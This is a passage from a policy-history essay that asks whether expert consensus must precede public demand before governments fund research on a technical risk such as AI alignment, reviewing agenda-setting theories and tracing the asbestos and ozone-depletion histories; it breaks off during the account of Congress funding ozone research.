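# Does Expert Consensus Have to Precede Public Demand for Funding a Technical Risk?

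## The question, and how to date agreement, concern and money

A technical risk is a danger that comes from a technology, a material or a natural process and that non-specialists can rarely detect themselves. Asbestos fibres scar the lungs of workers who breathed them in decades earlier. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, break down the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Pollution from power stations falls as acid rain on distant lakes. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might cool the planet, an effect called nuclear winter. New diseases can spread worldwide before anyone has a vaccine. In all five cases, researchers warned of the danger and other specialists disputed or confirmed the warnings. Public attention varied widely between cases, and governments funded research in some years and not in others.

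AI alignment, the problem of making artificial-intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is a more recent candidate for government funding. According to a familiar account, experts must first agree that a danger is real, then the public asks for action, and then governments pay. Large-scale alignment funding would therefore have to wait for AI researchers to settle their differences, but if the account is wrong, the funding could come sooner, or in a way that depends little on their agreement.

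On a strict reading of the account, the public will not ask for spending on a technical risk while specialists are still divided. One clean counterexample is enough to refute this. To count as clean, the demand must have come before the agreement by more than the uncertainty in either date, and the specialists must have been divided over whether the harm was real or what caused it, rather than over details of its size.

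In its loose form, the account is only that agreement among specialists makes funding more likely or larger. One counterexample does little to weaken that claim, just as one heavy smoker who lives to ninety doesn't overturn the finding that smoking shortens lives. A proper test would compare many risks on which experts agreed with many on which they did not, so five histories can give only weak evidence of the result.

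The reverse case, in which specialists agreed and nobody paid, shows that agreement is not sufficient. This is consistent with the strict claim, which says only that agreement is necessary, but it counts somewhat against the loose claim.

The account also combines two links, one from expert agreement to public demand and one from public demand to money, and either can fail without the other. Officials sometimes pay for research that hardly anyone outside government has asked for. In those cases, what the public needed to hear first may be irrelevant to funding.

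### Four dates

Testing the account takes four dates for each risk: a credible warning, expert agreement, public concern or demand, and a large research budget.

A credible warning is the first published finding or argument by qualified researchers that a specific harm is likely, and it is dated by its publication. A private suspicion does not count, even if it is well founded, because people who haven't heard it cannot act on it. For CFCs the date is June 1974. That month, according to the sociologist Grundmann in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published in *Nature* the hypothesis that these gases could damage the ozone layer.

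Expert agreement, or consensus, dates from the publication of a recognised scientific assessment that states the cause and direction of the harm, without substantial dissent among specialists. An assessment is a formal review of the research, written for decision makers. Specialists may still disagree about how large the harm will be, but not about what causes it. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, reads the 1988 report of the Ozone Trends Panel as a consensus that ozone was declining worldwide, but not about why. On that reading, the report marked only partial agreement.

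Whether science appears to have come before policy can depend on whether it is dated from the first warning or from expert agreement. When the United States moved in 1977 to ban CFCs from spray cans, it acted, as Grundmann stresses, on a hypothesis and model calculations. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Science came first if it is dated from the 1974 paper, but policy may have come first if science is dated from an assessment.

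The time between a warning and expert agreement also varies. In *Science and Environmental Policy*, Sarewitz argues that vigorous research tends to postpone consensus in the short run, because good research raises new questions faster than it settles old ones. If he is right, a large research budget can delay agreement.

Public concern means that people say they are worried. It is dated from polls or, where none exist, from the first sustained rise in press coverage. Concern may predate the first poll that asked about it, and press coverage reflects editors' choices as much as readers' feelings. Public demand means that people act on their concern, through boycotts, letters, lawsuits, campaigns or votes. It is dated from the first such action on a substantial scale, so a case can have a date for concern but none for demand. Demand is stronger evidence than concern because acting requires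 more of people than answering a pollster does.

A research budget counts as large once dedicated research money reaches at least ten times its earlier level or a legislature gives a named multi-year programme its own appropriation (money set aside by law for that purpose), whichever happens first. The threshold is high because spending can rise through inertia, without any politician taking an interest, for instance when more people become entitled to a benefit. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, declined for this reason to use budget changes alone as a measure of political attention. A tenfold rise or a new programme created by law is much harder to explain by inertia.

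Research money needs to be counted separately from money for regulation, clean-up and compensation. Compensation is paid for injuries that have already happened, and the amount depends on the courts and the number of people hurt. Regulation may cost a government very little but an industry a great deal. Adding such sums to research spending would make a costly risk look well studied even if little had been spent on research.

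Governments can also pay for research instead of acting. Sarewitz reports that when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed new limits on fine particles in the air, members of Congress who opposed the limits called for more research. He puts the cost of the federal research programme on global change at $1.8 billion a year in the late 1990s (about $3.5 billion in 2025 dollars), when, in his judgement, the country had taken no meaningful action on greenhouse gases. A large research budget is therefore evidence that a government wanted an answer, or wanted to be seen looking for one, but not that it accepted the warning.

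Sums appear in the currency of the time and in 2025 US dollars. Amounts in other currencies are converted to US dollars at that year's average exchange rate, then adjusted for inflation using annual averages of the US Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U). By this index, a dollar in 1970 equals a little over eight dollars in 2025, and a dollar in 1980 equals nearly four. The tenfold test is applied after adjusting for inflation, which matters most for the 1970s, when US consumer prices more than doubled.

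### The linear model

Scholars of science policy use the term "linear model" for the familiar belief that science first becomes certain, the public then asks for action, and policy and money follow. Grundmann traces an older version, about knowledge in general, to the American science administrator Vannevar Bush in 1945, in which basic research produces a true description of the world, applied research fits it to particular problems, and engineers or officials put it to use. In the linear model, decision makers change course when they receive new information. If they don't, something such as ignorance, vested interests or missing data must be in the way, and the remedy is to remove it. On this view, good policy requires "getting the science right" first.

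Sarewitz presents the environmental version as a flowchart. First, someone identifies a problem. Scientists then build a conceptual model of the physical and biochemical processes, gather data on natural and human causes, and produce a quantitative model with predictions. Political considerations enter only after that, including regional interests, costs and benefits, and aesthetic preferences. Officials weigh everything, develop a policy and arrive at a solution.

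This chart shows a problem with the claim that agreement must come before research money. Somebody has to pay for the data and the models, so some research money must come before the certainty it is meant to produce. A defender can reasonably reply that modest grants produce the certainty and large budgets come afterwards, which is the version of the claim that a tenfold threshold can test. This reply is more convincing for research into remedies, which is easier to justify once specialists agree, than for research into whether a harm is real, which is most useful while they still disagree. Alignment research leans towards remedies, so histories of research into whether a harm exists are an imperfect guide to it.

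Sarewitz thinks the model gets the order roughly backwards. The United States passed a long series of environmental laws from the late 1960s through the 1970s, often against determined opposition from industry. He attributes them to a wave of popular support that rested on changing values, at a time when the science was suggestive but seldom beyond dispute. The public's commitment then stimulated new research. On this view, concern comes first, money second and agreement, if it comes, last. He argues this in general terms and does not date the steps for each risk, so his ordering is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding.

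### Four rival accounts

The economist Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed that public attention to domestic problems moves through five stages. In the first, the "pre-problem" stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but the public is not. In the second, a series of dramatic events suddenly alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. In the fourth, they lose interest through discouragement, fear or boredom, and their attention shifts to another problem. In the fifth, the original problem gets little attention, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created in the 1960s as part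 of the War on Poverty and was still operating after public concern about poverty had faded.

Downs's cycle requires only that some experts be worried, not that they agree. He also limited it to problems that hurt a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, that stem from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and that cannot excite people for long. A risk that threatens everyone equally, as nuclear winter would, does not obviously qualify.

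Downs worked from impressions, which Peters and Hogwood checked by coding 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between March 1933 and July 1982. Activity in a policy area peaked either during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In the five areas where they could compare, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Environmental bodies do not appear in their count until the 1960s. Their evidence supports Downs on persistence, which matters for funding because it suggests that a short burst of alarm can leave behind a long-lived programme. The evidence is weaker on sequence, because counts by decade cannot show whether concern came two years before a new agency or followed it. The counts also cover agencies rather than research budgets.

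While Downs tracked the public, the political scientist Kingdon (1984) studied what officials and specialists were doing at the same time, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He borrowed from earlier work on organisations the idea that problems, solutions and participants develop independently. Specialists circulate proposals for years, over lunch, in hearings and in draft bills. Many of these proposals exist because someone likes them or stands to gain, whether or not there is yet a problem for them to solve. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, give the current form of the theory. Streams of problems, policy ideas and politics run separately until a "policy window" briefly allows someone to join them. The people who do this, "policy entrepreneurs", spend time and money on showing that their favoured solution fits the current problem.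 Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists major events and public feedback on existing programmes as ways that problems enter the problem stream.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that the steps can happen in any order and that most policy windows close without action. A solution may have to exist before anyone pays attention to the problem, because attention tends to shift before officials can design one from scratch.

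That flexibility is also the theory's weakness, because if every order is possible, no set of dates can refute it. DeLeo and colleagues repeat an earlier review's complaint that analysts use Kingdon's terms without sharing his definitions. Dates can still test the theory's narrower prediction that someone had put forward a research plan, or at least an outline of one, before the money came.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a risk up the public and political agenda. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, describe such events as rare and harmful. These events can reveal present and possible future harms, mobilise people to deal with policy failures, and open Kingdon's window. Birkland and Schwaeble add that the effects vary over time and between policy areas, so the theory does not imply that every disaster will lead to funding. It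 does imply that large budgets should cluster soon after events, whatever the state of expert opinion. A risk that has never produced a visible event, or could produce one only by destroying the society that would respond to it, should be hard to fund even if every specialist agrees.

The remaining account gives experts the largest role and the public the smallest. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expertise in international politics, Haas (1992) studied what he called epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised competence in a field. Their members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Officials turn to such a network for advice on questions they do not understand. Members take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, and their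 views become part of how those bodies work.

Haas acknowledged that officials often break from habit and seek advice only after a crisis. He also noted that a scientific report can itself be the crisis if it reaches the news and alarms the public and policymakers at the same time. His companion article, *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), credits one such expert network with influencing both the timing and the strictness of the rules on CFCs.

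Agreement within an epistemic community is narrower than agreement among experts generally. Its members agree with each other and want something done, but specialists outside the network may think they are wrong, and no assessment may have settled the matter. A well-placed network could therefore obtain research money just by issuing a warning. Haas conceded, however, that leaders may take only the advice that serves ends they already had, and that politics tends to decide when scientific evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps.

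In terms of the four dates, the accounts lead one to expect the following.

| Account | Expected order | Hard to reconcile with it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Warning, agreement, public demand, large research budget | Demand or a large budget while specialists still dispute the cause |
| Sarewitz | Public concern, research budget, agreement | Large budgets for risks that the public ignores |
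| Downs | Warning, dramatic events, public concern, budget; agreement at any point | A budget that arrives long before or long after the peak of concern |
| Kingdon | Any order, provided that a proposal exists before the budget | A budget with no earlier proposal behind it |
| Birkland and Schwaeble | Focusing event, public concern, budget; agreement at any point | Large budgets that regularly appear without any event |
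| Haas | Warning, agreement within a network, budget; public concern optional | A budget won without the network's help or against its advice |

Many histories would fit several rows at once. If a risk had a warning, an assessment, a disaster and a budget in that order, its history would fit the linear model, and it would also fit the accounts of Downs, Kingdon and Haas. The histories that distinguish the accounts are those in which specialists agreed and no event followed, or an event brought money while specialists were still arguing.

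## Asbestos, 1898–2026: medical agreement decades before public alarm

Asbestos is the commercial name for a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid and can be spun into yarn. Manufacturers began using it widely in the late nineteenth century, first for insulation and fireproof cloth and later for brake linings and other products. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, as well as lung cancer and mesothelioma, a rare tumour usually in the lining of the chest. Doctors recognised these diseases decades apart, so each needs its own date of medical agreement.

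### Asbestosis

Britain's first warning came from the Home Office's women factory inspectors, in their annual report for 1898. *Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998) quotes one of them, a Miss Deane, who described the particles under a microscope as sharp and jagged and wrote that their effects "have been found to be injurious". This only just meets the standard for a credible warning, because it named a harm but gave no count of cases. Few people can have noticed it, and the following year's report had fewer than six lines on asbestos in 536 pages.

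According to Merewether and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930), an official survey of the industry in 1910–11 revealed no serious hazard, and official animal experiments in 1912 produced only mild scarring. In 1924 William Cooke described in the *British Medical Journal* the death of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale. She also had tuberculosis, which left some doubt about the cause. In February 1928 the inspectors learned of the case of a Glasgow asbestos worker who did not have tuberculosis, and they began an inquiry the next month.

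Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, studied 363 of the roughly 2,200 people in Britain who breathed nearly pure asbestos dust at work, after excluding 11 others whose earlier jobs, such as quarrying or coal mining, might have scarred their lungs. He found definite scarring in 95 of them (26.2 per cent). Because he had deliberately favoured long-serving workers, he adjusted the rate for these parts of the industry to slightly under one in eight. He found no definite case among people with less than five years' exposure, but about four in five of those with twenty years or more were affected. The disease also appeared sooner in the dustier processes, as one would expect if dust was the cause.

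This report, which reached Parliament in March 1930, marks expert agreement on asbestosis because it was a formal review that stated the cause, and the inspectors, the leading manufacturers and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) all accepted it. The government issued regulations on 31 December 1931, after officials negotiated them with the manufacturers and then the TUC. Almost nobody else took part. According to Bartrip, even the first question in the House of Commons came a month after the inquiry began. Britain therefore went from expert agreement to regulation without the public demand that the linear model places between them.

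Historians dispute whether medical agreement came slowly. Some date the first warning to 1898, while Bartrip dates it to the 1920s and attributes the charge of delay to hindsight. Thomas Legge, a medical inspector for 28 years, judged himself more harshly, writing that opportunities for discovery and prevention "were badly missed". Agreement took 32 years from the earlier date or six from the later one, and the public played no part in either period.

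### Lung cancer and mesothelioma

Two American doctors, Lynch and Smith, first suggested a link between asbestosis and lung cancer in 1935. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts that three German papers and an Austrian review supported the link in 1938, and that two of the German researchers, Nordmann and Sorge, produced lung tumours in mice that had inhaled asbestos. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer with asbestosis a compensable disease.

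English-speaking specialists took longer to accept the link between asbestos and lung cancer. In 1953 Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its Rochdale factory. Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in places where they could breathe asbestos dust. Thirty-nine had died, 11 of them from lung cancer. At national death rates, 15.4 deaths would have been expected, including 0.8 from lung cancer. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, reports that Doll published in 1955 against the company's wishes.

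The evidence on mesothelioma came from South Africa. Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, described 33 cases, all but one with probable exposure to crocidolite, or blue asbestos. Many of the patients had never been miners, including housewives, cattle herders and an accountant who had left the mining district at age seven. The doctors found the link only when they asked where each patient had lived as well as worked. The study had no comparison group, and Wagner and his colleagues called it preliminary. Its strength was that the tumour was so rare that pathologists in Johannesburg had not found it in any of 10,000 other lungs over five years.

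In 1964 some investigators still considered the link between asbestos and lung cancer unproved. Many of the known cases came from autopsies, and doctors are more likely to examine unusual deaths. Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964), in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, avoided this bias by using union records to trace all 632 insulation workers on the rolls in New York and Newark at the end of 1942. In the next twenty years 45 of them died of cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lungs), against 6.6 expected, and four of the 255 deaths from all causes involved mesothelioma.

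Smoking was the obvious alternative explanation. The researchers did not know the dead men's smoking habits, so they estimated the most that smoking could explain. If every man had smoked at least a pack a day and asbestos had been harmless, the lung cancer death rate would have been about 3.4 times the national rate. The observed rate was 6.8 times the national rate.

Irving Selikoff, a physician at Mount Sinai Hospital, presented this work at a conference in New York later in 1964, where speakers from several countries reported similar findings. Newhouse and Thompson (1965) added a London series in which 16 to 55 years passed between first exposure and the final illness. The review *Mortality among workers exposed to asbestos at the shipyard of Genoa, Italy* dates the unequivocal link with mesothelioma to the 1960s and early 1970s. IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization,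 convened specialists in Lyon in 1972 for a formal assessment and published their findings on both cancers in 1973.

| Disease | Credible warning | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1898, or 1924 for the first detailed case | 1930 |
| Lung cancer | 1935 | About 1964 in practice; 1973 by formal assessment |
| Mesothelioma | 1960 | Late 1960s in practice; 1973 by formal assessment |

### Why the public was slow to worry

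For decades the victims were few and scattered. The 1921 census counted 3,762 people in the British asbestos industry, and most did not stay long. Of the 775 workers whose service Merewether tabulated, 483 had been in the work for less than five years. Those who fell ill had often left, and doctors easily mistook asbestosis for tuberculosis. The men in Selikoff's group who died of asbestosis did so an average of 45.8 years after first handling asbestos. Greenberg and Davies (1974) put the number of definite mesotheliomas observed in Britain at only about 120 a year, though they thought the true figure might be considerably higher. By the 2010s, mesothelioma was killing more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

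Latency could also make dangerous work look safe. During the Second World War, the US Navy and the Maritime Commission surveyed four shipyards and found three cases of asbestosis among pipe coverers. The investigators concluded that the job was safe below a certain level of dust. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that most of the men had been exposed for under five years, too short a time for the disease to show. Health was not the priority either, and Philip Drinker, a health consultant to the Commission, wrote that "often we must condone practices that we would not accept in peacetime".

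Companies and government ministers withheld some of the evidence. In the early 1940s Leroy Gardner, at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, saw tumours in mice that had inhaled chrysotile, or white asbestos. Schepers (1995) reports that Gardner called some of the tumours malignant and blamed the fibres. Asbestos firms had paid for the research and controlled its publication. In Britain, Tweedale found that the medical officer of Turner & Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers, resigned in 1965 after the company refused to let him publish cases of mesothelioma. Doll chaired two government inquiries, in 1968 and 1971, which concluded that no exposure was completely free of risk, but ministers withheld both reports until 1975.

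Secrecy explains only part of the delay, because the most important findings were public. Anyone could buy Merewether and Price's report for a little over a shilling. Doll's paper appeared in a medical journal, and the bad publicity the company feared never came. Long latency and the small number of people at risk probably mattered more, because they left most readers with no reason to think the findings concerned them.

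### Lawsuits, television and schools

Selikoff's findings brought asbestos its first wave of bad publicity in 1964, and in 1968 the *New Yorker* published a long article about it by Paul Brodeur. In the United States, lawsuits then turned public concern into demand. Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, had sued the manufacturers for failing to warn him, and in 1973 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his award. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) dates the modern era of asbestos litigation from that decision. Thousands of suits followed, and in 1982 they drove Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, to seek bankruptcy protection.

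British concern centred on a factory at Hebden Bridge in Yorkshire, where many former workers were dying. According to Tweedale, the scandal forced the government to open a public inquiry in 1976. In July 1982 Yorkshire Television broadcast *Alice: A Fight for Life*, a documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had worked at the factory for a few months as a teenager and was dying of mesothelioma. The government tightened its exposure limits soon afterwards.

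Sustained public concern therefore dates from the mid-1970s, about 45 years after experts agreed on asbestosis. The gap is much shorter for the cancers, which were what frightened people. It is roughly a decade from the 1964 conference and only a few years from the IARC assessment. Asbestos supports the claim that experts can agree long before the public cares, but only asbestosis shows a gap of several decades.

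Asbestos in American schools then spread the fear beyond workers' families. Builders had sprayed asbestos on ceilings for fireproofing and soundproofing until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most such spraying in the 1970s. Some of these ceilings later crumbled into classrooms. In 1982 the EPA ordered schools to inspect for loose asbestos and tell parents what they found. Congress authorised $600 million in grants and loans for schools in 1984 (about $1.9 billion in 2025 dollars). In 1986 it passed the Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act, which required schools to inspect their buildings and keep a management plan. The act did not generally require schools to remove asbestos, but many removed it anyway.

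### When the public worried more than many specialists

By 1990 the positions had partly reversed. That January, Brooke Mossman and four colleagues argued in *Science* that the available data did not support treating the low levels of asbestos in schools and other buildings as a health hazard. They compared the estimated risk from asbestos in schools, at most about 0.1 deaths per million people a year, with 10 per million for playing high-school football. They also thought chrysotile, the main type in American buildings, was much less likely to cause mesothelioma than crocidolite. They warned that careless removal could put more fibres into the air than leaving the material alone.

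Selikoff and his allies disagreed. They expected a "third wave" of disease among people exposed to asbestos already in place, after waves among those who made it and those who installed it. They thought caretakers, repair workers and firefighters would be most at risk because they disturb the material. They also held that chrysotile could cause mesothelioma as well as lung cancer.

The best measurements came from the Health Effects Institute, an American research body that ran a separate asbestos programme at the request of Congress. Its 1991 review found an average of about 0.0005 fibres per millilitre of air in schools. It estimated that this level would cause six premature cancer deaths per million pupils exposed throughout their schooling. For workers exposed for twenty years to 0.1 fibres per millilitre, half the American workplace limit at the time, it estimated about 2,000 per million.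 These figures support Mossman on ordinary pupils but do not refute Selikoff on caretakers, because an average hides caretakers' brief, heavy exposures.

Reassurance did little to calm parents. When New York City discovered in 1993 that its school inspections had been unreliable, officials delayed the start of term by more than a week. People were demanding costly action that many specialists thought unnecessary, but this is not a clear counterexample to the strict claim, because the specialists agreed that asbestos could kill. They disagreed about how much risk remained at very low doses.

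### Where the money went

Compensation took by far the largest share. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a RAND study by Stephen Carroll and colleagues, counted about 730,000 American claimants by the end of 2002. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion. That is at least $125 billion in 2025 dollars, and the true figure is higher because much of the money was spent in earlier years, when each dollar bought more. Claimants kept only about 42 per cent, and legal costs absorbed the rest. Schools spent less. The EPA expected its rules under the 1986 act to cost about $3 billion over thirty years, or roughly $9 billion in 2025 dollars.

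Research cost very little by comparison. One medical inspector and one engineer produced the 1930 report, and Doll and Selikoff relied largely on existing records. No continuous series of government spending on asbestos research appears to exist, so a direct tenfold test is impossible. The Health Effects Institute's programme came closest to a large research budget, because it had a name and earmarked federal money. But it received only a few million dollars a year, partly from private donors, and began in 1989, long after experts had agreed on all three diseases. Asbestos is better treated as a case in which experts agreed, the public eventually demanded action, and most of the money went to things other than research.

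One explanation is that a known remedy left little for researchers to do. The chief inspector of factories wrote in 1930 that the answer was to suppress the dust, "as in the case of so many industrial diseases". Merewether expected asbestosis to disappear almost completely as ventilation improved. Manufacturers experimented with fans and hoods, and officials wrote the results into the regulations. On this view, controlling asbestos required enforcement and engineering, and later a ban, more than scientific research.

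The explanation fits factories in the 1930s best. Bartrip notes that recorded deaths from asbestosis doubled between 1931 and 1957, while asbestos imports rose by more than 600 per cent. This comparison makes the regulations look more effective than they were, because many of the people exposed to the extra asbestos would not fall ill for decades. But Doll also found that the risk had fallen among men who started work later.

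Outside the factories, the remedy was much less complete than officials believed. The regulations left out insulation work on board ships, and only 10 of Newhouse and Thompson's 31 patients with occupational exposure had held jobs that the rules covered. Officials had also set their threshold for action at the dust level in ordinary spinning, using only evidence about scarring, before anyone had established the cancer risk. Britain later adopted a limit of two fibres per cubic centimetre. According to Tweedale, the statistician Julian Peto discredited that limit in 1978, after nearly a decade. Researchers could have spent those years studying safe doses, substitute materials or treatments for mesothelioma.

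Research budgets stayed small partly because of a half-wrong belief that the remedy was known. Companies' control of health records also made independent studies harder. After the 1960s, belief in a known remedy again becomes a stronger explanation for the small budgets, because countries could stop using asbestos without knowing exactly how dangerous each fibre was. It is far less clear whether alignment has a comparable remedy.

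### The American ban

The United States took decades to adopt even a simple remedy, a ban. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in 1991, ruling that the agency had not justified it under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Congress loosened the act's requirements for a ban in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, but gave some chemical plants several years to comply.

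Chemical industry groups challenged the new rule as too strict, while a union and several public health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Engelhardt (2026), writing for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, explained that none of the challengers had properly shown a right to sue, so the judges did not consider whether the ban was lawful. The rule remains in force as written, though it does not cover asbestos already in older buildings.

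## Ozone, 1969–1978: research money and a spray-can ban before scientific agreement

In the American dispute over the ozone layer, consumers were giving up spray cans and Congress was paying for research while chemists had a hypothesis but no measured loss of ozone to support it. This order was closer to the reverse of what happened in Britain with asbestos, where specialists agreed that the material scars the lungs about 45 years before the public worried about it.

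### How nitrogen oxides and chlorine destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up. Ultraviolet light from the sun splits some of the ordinary oxygen there into single atoms, and each atom can join an ordinary molecule to make ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would cause skin cancer if it reached the ground. Other reactions turn ozone back into ordinary oxygen, and the thickness of the ozone layer depends on the balance between ozone's formation and its destruction.

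Nitrogen oxides and chlorine speed up the destruction, in two steps.

| | Nitrogen oxides | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| The pollutant takes an atom from ozone | NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂ | Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ |
| It gives that atom to a free oxygen atom | NO₂ + O → NO + O₂ | ClO + O → Cl + O₂ |
| Overall result | O₃ + O → 2 O₂ | O₃ + O → 2 O₂ |

The nitric oxide (NO) or chlorine atom (Cl) acts as a catalyst: it comes out of the second step unchanged and can attack another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *How UCI saved the ozone layer* (Wilson and Vasich, 2023). The destruction stops when the chlorine joins a less reactive compound. In the 1970s researchers did not know all of these compounds, or how long each would hold its chlorine, so their estimates of ozone loss changed as they learned more.

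### The supersonic airliner

In the late 1960s the US Department of Transportation was developing the Supersonic Transport, a faster-than-sound airliner that would release nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere. Environmentalists objected to its sonic boom and its effect on the atmosphere. According to Lambright's *NASA and the Environment* (2005), a 1969 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the aircraft might well affect the stratosphere. The study recommended a permanent monitoring programme, but nobody set one up at the time.

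The first scientists to warn about ozone depletion had little public support. In 1970 the chemist Paul Crutzen suggested that nitrous oxide from fertilisers and burning fuel might deplete the ozone layer. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), few colleagues backed him openly, although many cited his papers. James McDonald of the University of Arizona told Congress that supersonic airliners threatened the ozone layer, but he also studied unidentified flying objects, which made him easy to discredit.

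Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, was harder to dismiss. In 1971 the *New York Times* obtained a leaked draft of his article for *Science*, in which he warned that a fleet of the aircraft would destroy enough ozone for the extra ultraviolet light to cause blindness. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined the question and found enough evidence to justify more research.

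Congress cancelled the airliner in 1971. According to Lambright, the Department of Transportation could save only a four-year research effort, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP). *Proceedings of the Fourth Conference on the Climatic Impact Assessment Program* (Broderick and Hard, 1976) collects the 55 papers presented at CIAP's final conference in February 1975, on topics ranging from reaction rates to the cost to airlines of limits on nitrogen oxides. CIAP concluded that exhaust from supersonic aircraft did threaten ozone. Andersen and colleagues credit CIAP's results with helping to end the American plans, but Congress had cancelled the airliner about four years before those results.

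CIAP was a named multi-year programme, but it counts as a large research budget only if it had its own appropriation. Lambright does not give its cost or say whether Congress funded it separately. If CIAP counts, large-scale ozone research began in 1971, years before any assessment, and officials started it mainly to salvage something from a cancelled aircraft project.

### A hypothesis about spray cans

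In 1973 a report commissioned by NASA, the US space agency, found that the planned Space Shuttle would release chlorine into the stratosphere, which gave the agency its own reason to study chlorine. Officials at the Johnson Space Center in Houston tried to suppress the report, but NASA headquarters overruled them, published it and set up an office to study the Shuttle's environmental effects.

The Shuttle was years from flying, but CFCs were already in spray cans in millions of bathrooms. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the two Irvine chemists who published the June 1974 warning, reasoned that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks these gases down, so they must drift upwards for years. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine, which would then destroy ozone.

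Laboratory chemistry made each step plausible, but nobody had observed the whole sequence in the atmosphere. Researchers had not yet detected chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere, which would have shown that the cycle was occurring there. Nor had anyone measured a loss of ozone. Ozone levels vary naturally, so a small decline could go unnoticed for years.

### The boycott and the industry's reply

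In 1974, Molina and Rowland held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and called for a boycott and a ban on cosmetic and convenience sprays containing CFCs. They warned that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

Andersen and colleagues describe boycotts and local bans in Oregon and in the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor. The consumer-goods company SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry in 1975 by switching propellants and advertising against CFC sprays. Gillette and others followed. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* also dates the rise of spray cans as a major political issue to the mid-1970s.

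Sales figures support this dating. CFC releases from American aerosols fell about 41 per cent before any federal ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported a similar fall in propellant sales in its final rule of March 1978 (copy in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*, 2024). The head of the FDA attributed most of the fall to publicity about the gases and took it as a strong sign of public support for a ban.

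The figures probably overstate the boycott, because they combine consumers who stopped buying sprays with companies that changed the propellant. Companies also had a financial reason to switch, since sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less (roughly 40 cents to a dollar in 2025 money), and by 1977 manufacturers knew a ban was likely. Counts of press stories or letters to Congress would date public demand more precisely, but neither Lambright nor Andersen and colleagues provide them. The local bans and SC Johnson's change of course are better evidence for the early years, because both came before federal agencies had proposed anything. They put the start of public demand in 1974 or 1975.

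Most of the industry fought back. CFC manufacturers questioned the science in full-page newspaper advertisements. The trade journal *Aerosol Age* speculated that Rowland worked for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Andersen and colleagues also describe blacklisting of academics and students who used their science to argue for regulation.

The industry paid for research too. In 1972, two years before the warning, the chemical company DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what happened to the gases after release. Nineteen companies then formed a research panel that eventually spent at least $20 million at universities and government laboratories. Meanwhile, according to Andersen and colleagues, companies quietly discouraged federal funding for research that seemed likely to implicate CFCs.

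### Congress pays for research

By late 1974 federal officials expected a new research programme and were discussing which agency should run it. CIAP was ending, and the Department of Transportation considered its job done. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was lobbying for the role. NASA wanted it too, but only if the programme was permanent. NASA already had an office working on the problem and strong allies in Congress.

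One of those friends was Frank Moss, a Democrat from Utah who chaired the Senate committee overseeing NASA. Lambright dates the committee's first hearings to December 1974, while *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) dates them to January 1975. Moss said that there was little experimental evidence for the theory and that the people working on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere perhaps numbered no "more than a hundred in the entire world". He saw this lack of knowledge as a reason to spend money, and said everyone agreed that the country needed a major research programme.

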